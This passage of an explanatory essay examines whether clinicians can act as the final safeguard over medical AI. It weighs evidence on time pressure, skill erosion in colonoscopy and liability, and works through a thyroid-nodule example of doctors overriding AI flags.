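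Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, focuses on what clinicians can know. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his example of a program that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where its developers trained it but failed elsewhere. The program had learned to recognise features of that hospital, which a doctor looking at one X-ray would be unlikely to notice. In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight duties, with training and support. In the long term, he wants developers to test AI as an independent tool that works safely with little clinical supervision, and experts to audit random samples of its output.

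In a 2022 paper on algorithms in government, Ben Green called for evidence that people can oversee a system before a rule relies on them to do so. He also argued that oversight requirements can give agencies a false sense of security and help them and their suppliers avoid blame.

Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system. The operator then protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, group this idea with a later warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. Both ideas support the third premise more than the second, because they describe where blame tends to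 fall, not whether a particular clinician could have caught the error.

### Keeping the clinician but changing the job

Davy van de Sande of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and his colleagues accept that a clinician's presence isn't enough, but they would keep the clinician and change the conditions of the work. According to Duke Health, where one of them works, they require the clinician to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. These conditions overlap with those Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, but van de Sande's group lists time explicitly.

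In the thyroid case, the doctor would need to know how often the tool wrongly flags cysts and have a few minutes to look at the scan again. The doctor would also need the clinic's permission to decline the biopsy and a practical way to stop it. If the software has already sent a referral that nobody can cancel, the doctor has only the permission. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for these conditions from the time they buy a system until they retire it.

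Atiku and colleagues narrow the question to one reviewer and one task. They call it "oversight asymmetry" when a hospital expects someone to verify and correct AI output but doesn't give them the time, knowledge or authority to do it well. A doctor could have time to check a two-line summary but not a discharge letter that draws on months of notes. A hospital can check for this asymmetry before it installs an AI tool, whereas the moral crumple zone describes what happens after a failure.

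Workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggest that the job also has to be bearable. The researchers asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI often misgraded. They wanted clear duties, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. The paper turns these wishes into twelve recommendations for interfaces, but the workshops didn't test whether following them would help people catch more errors.

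Airlines faced a similar problem decades earlier. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by eye doctors and Lufthansa flight safety staff, describes how automation made flying safer but left some pilots less able to fly by hand. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the auto-throttle to control their speed without realising they had set it up wrongly, and the plane crashed in San Francisco.

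Airlines and regulators responded by investing in pilots as well as machines. Pilots compare altitude and fuel with the flight plan at regular intervals, which keeps them engaged. European rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. If pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step or switch it off. They are also not allowed to use automatic landing in crosswinds above the certified limit, so nobody expects them to rescue a system working outside its range. The software in the Scottish GEMINI study similarly excluded examinations outside its intended use.

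Ong and colleagues acknowledge that patients vary far more than aircraft do and that aviation has stronger central governance. Pilots also tend to find out quickly when they were wrong to trust the automation. A radiologist who misses a cancer may find out two years later or never, so radiologists learn much less from experience about when to distrust their software.

These proposals answer different premises:

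| Proposal | Clinician as final safeguard | Time, information and authority | Answering for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Sande's four conditions | Keeps this role | Makes them a requirement | Leaves this open |
| Interfaces from the grading workshops | Keeps this role | Clarifies duties and shows how the AI works | Leaves this open |
| Practice and simulators, as in aviation | Keeps this role | Maintains skill and awareness | Leaves this mostly open |
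| Price's independent systems | Ends this role for individual cases | Makes them less necessary | Leaves this open |
| Liability for institutions | Leaves this open | Gives institutions a reason to provide them | Moves part of it to hospitals and developers |

A hospital could therefore meet all four of van de Sande's conditions and still leave a doctor to answer alone for an error that few people would have caught. Price's long-term proposal avoids this for individual cases, but only if the software is safe on its own. His random audits would also be slow to find missed cancers, because so few of the women cleared by screening software have cancer.

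### Do clinicians have enough time?

Software both saves time and creates new work, so the evidence on time is mixed. If a programme cut its readings by 44%, as in MASAI, but kept its total reading hours the same, each reading could take almost 80% longer, or nearly 54 seconds instead of 30. But a programme that buys software because it is short of radiologists will probably use the saved hours for other patients.

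At the speeds measured at Northwestern, AI drafts let a radiologist finish about 22.5 plain X-ray reports an hour instead of 19. If the radiologist spent 18 more seconds checking each draft, as one radiologist did when shown a model's reasoning, the rate would drop to about 20. By this rough calculation, a department that scheduled 22 reports an hour would leave no time for the extra checking.

Atiku and colleagues found similar worries in health workers' discussions on Reddit. Some described AI that drafted documents faster but left them to check the sources and correct the text. In two discussions, people predicted that employers would use the time saved to assign more work. This is weak evidence, since only seven of the 64 discussions collected were about AI documentation or communication, and nobody could verify what contributors said about their jobs.

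A quick reading can still be careful. PRAIM's radiologists read mammograms that the software had tagged "normal" quickly and still found some cancers among them. To show that haste makes readers miss the software's errors, researchers would have to give similar readers different amounts of time and count how many errors they caught.

More time also wouldn't help with every error. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that an endoscopist, a doctor who examines the bowel with a camera, usually can't inspect the software's training data, change an update or detect drift alone. The second premise is therefore convincing for faults that show up only across many patients, such as those of Price's pneumonia program. It is weaker for a false mark on one image, which experienced readers often dismiss correctly.

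### Do clinicians lose their skills?

Even a clinician with enough time needs the skill to judge the case. The best-known evidence that AI may erode this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths during the examination. They looked only at examinations without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The *Augmentation or erosion* review gives their figures:

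| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall of six percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The result is more worrying because the 19 endoscopists were experienced.

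But the study had no group of endoscopists who went without AI throughout. The patients examined without AI may have been different after its introduction, or detection may have fallen for seasonal or other reasons. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. The endoscopists may instead have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to the software's help, and a few weeks without it might correct that.

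The review's search of four databases up to August 2026 found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. The result may not apply to radiologists, who read still images and can go back to them.

Software can be worth using even if clinicians' skills decline. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.8% of examinations with AI and 40.4% without it. If a clinic saw both this improvement and a decline in skill, patients examined with the software would probably gain more than they lost from the decline. The loss would matter most when the software was unavailable or missed a growth, which is when the clinician has to act as the safeguard.

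Ong and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and occasional unannounced breaks from it. They would use the cases handled without AI to measure whether clinicians' skills were declining. They note that Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its human graders regularly, while most doctors face no such test after their specialist examinations.

Measuring one doctor's skill takes many cases. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 40 unaided examinations each per three-month period. With a normal detection rate of 28.4%, the standard error for 40 examinations is about seven percentage points, so a six-point fall could easily be chance. A doctor would need about 226 unaided examinations for a fall of that size to equal two standard errors. If AI helped as much as it did in Repici's trial, about 33 of those 226 patients would leave with no adenoma found when an examination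 with AI would have found one.

Radiology departments can largely avoid this drawback by having radiologists practise on old mammograms with known outcomes. An endoscopist can't practise the whole task on old recordings, because someone else has already decided where to point the camera. Ong and colleagues suggest delaying trainees' access to AI until the trainees are competent without it. They worry that trainees who start with AI may never acquire the skills that older doctors could lose.

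### Who answers for an error?

Negligence law judges a doctor against customary practice, but hospitals have adopted AI unevenly, so neither using it nor ignoring it is yet customary. *Augmentation or erosion* explains that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting a correct AI flag can hurt a radiologist's defence. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues, American adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if AI had flagged the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. Telling them how often such flags are false made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. However, a written summary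 is a poor substitute for a trial, where jurors hear from experts on both sides and discuss the verdict.

Real cases are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who writes that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has also received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. These reports don't show how courts will divide responsibility.

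The clinician won't necessarily bear all the liability. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* explains that a hospital may share liability if it deploys an untested tool or fails to train its staff, and a developer may be liable for a flawed system. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that the clinician alone is liable. But the clinician's name is on the report, and an investigation or complaint can harm the clinician even if a court later blames someone else.

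*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility by what each party can control. Developers would be responsible for documenting the software's limits and validating updates, hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output for the patient in front of them. This seems fair, though an error can involve all three. If a developer mentions a weakness on page 40 of a manual and the hospital leaves it out of the training, it is hard to say how much blame belongs to the doctor who didn't know about it.

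Patients may want clinicians to keep overseeing AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. Endoscopists worried about liability, extra work and dependence on AI.

### What does the thyroid doctor gain by disagreeing?

The thyroid case shows how these pressures could affect a decision even if the doctor has enough time and skill. Moorthy (2026), in *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, reports that fewer than 10% of thyroid nodules (lumps in the gland) are malignant, and that most of these cancers are very small, grow slowly, and rarely affect survival.

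Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 nodules, of which 100 are cancers, the top of that range. The software flags 90 of the cancers and 180 of the 900 benign nodules. The doctor examines the same 270 flagged nodules and judges nine of the cancers and 126 of the benign ones to be harmless. (These rates for the software and the doctor are invented.)

The doctor therefore disagrees with 135 flags and is right about 126 of them. If the doctor overrides all 135, 126 patients avoid a needless biopsy and nine have a delayed diagnosis. Overriding is better for patients as a group unless one delayed diagnosis does more harm than 14 needless biopsies. Since most of these cancers grow slowly, many people might accept that trade.

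The costs look different to the doctor:

| | The nodule is cancer | The nodule is benign |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor accepts the flag | Little extra work, and a prompt diagnosis | Little extra work, and a needless biopsy that looks cautious |
| The doctor overrides the flag | Possible liability for the delay | Time to document, reassure and justify |

Overriding an AI flag exposes the doctor to legal risk even when it is the right decision. Accepting one also carries some risk, since a needless biopsy can cause harm, but a patient is probably less likely to sue over a biopsy that finds nothing than over a missed cancer. The doctor so has a personal reason to accept flags even when overriding them would be better for the patient. Doctors may therefore order extra tests to protect themselves, though *Augmentation or erosion* describes that effect as plausible but untested.

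The clinic could start by using the same short form whether the doctor accepts or overrides a flag. The doctor could record the nodule's features before seeing the flag, and the system could copy them into the form. This would make the 135 overrides quicker to document and leave evidence that the doctor had looked carefully. It fits Sokol's advice that doctors record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than the fact that the software made it.

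The clinic could also ask a colleague to settle each disagreement, as the philosophers Kempt and Nagel recommend. This would share the decision but require 135 extra readings. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) object to using one rule for every disagreement, whether that rule is to defer to the software, overrule it or get a second opinion. In their hypothetical case, software recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a small clot in the lung. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who has bled before and is afraid of the drugs, and the medical evidence doesn't clearly favour either choice. A second doctor couldn't settle this disagreement by looking at the scan. In the thyroid case, the disagreement is about what the image shows, so a second look is more useful.

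A higher threshold would reduce disagreements but increase missed cancers. *From model failure to system harm* recommends working out before deployment how a threshold will affect referrals and waiting times, because a setting that detects more disease can still make care worse if specialists can't see all the extra patients. It also recommends specifying who has to verify, override, escalate and document.

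With any of these changes, the doctor still faces legal risk from the nine delayed diagnoses. The hospital could agree to defend any doctor who followed its procedure and recorded a reason, and the law could make hospitals and developers pay a larger share of claims, as Abulibdeh and colleagues propose. Either measure would make it easier for doctors to use their own judgement. A hospital worried about claims might instead tell its doctors to biopsy every flagged nodule, particularly if it earns a fee for each biopsy.

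The clinic would therefore have to audit both the needless biopsies that follow accepted flags and the delayed diagnoses that follow overrides. If it investigates only the delayed diagnoses, doctors will learn that accepting the flag is safer for them, even when it is worse for their patients.
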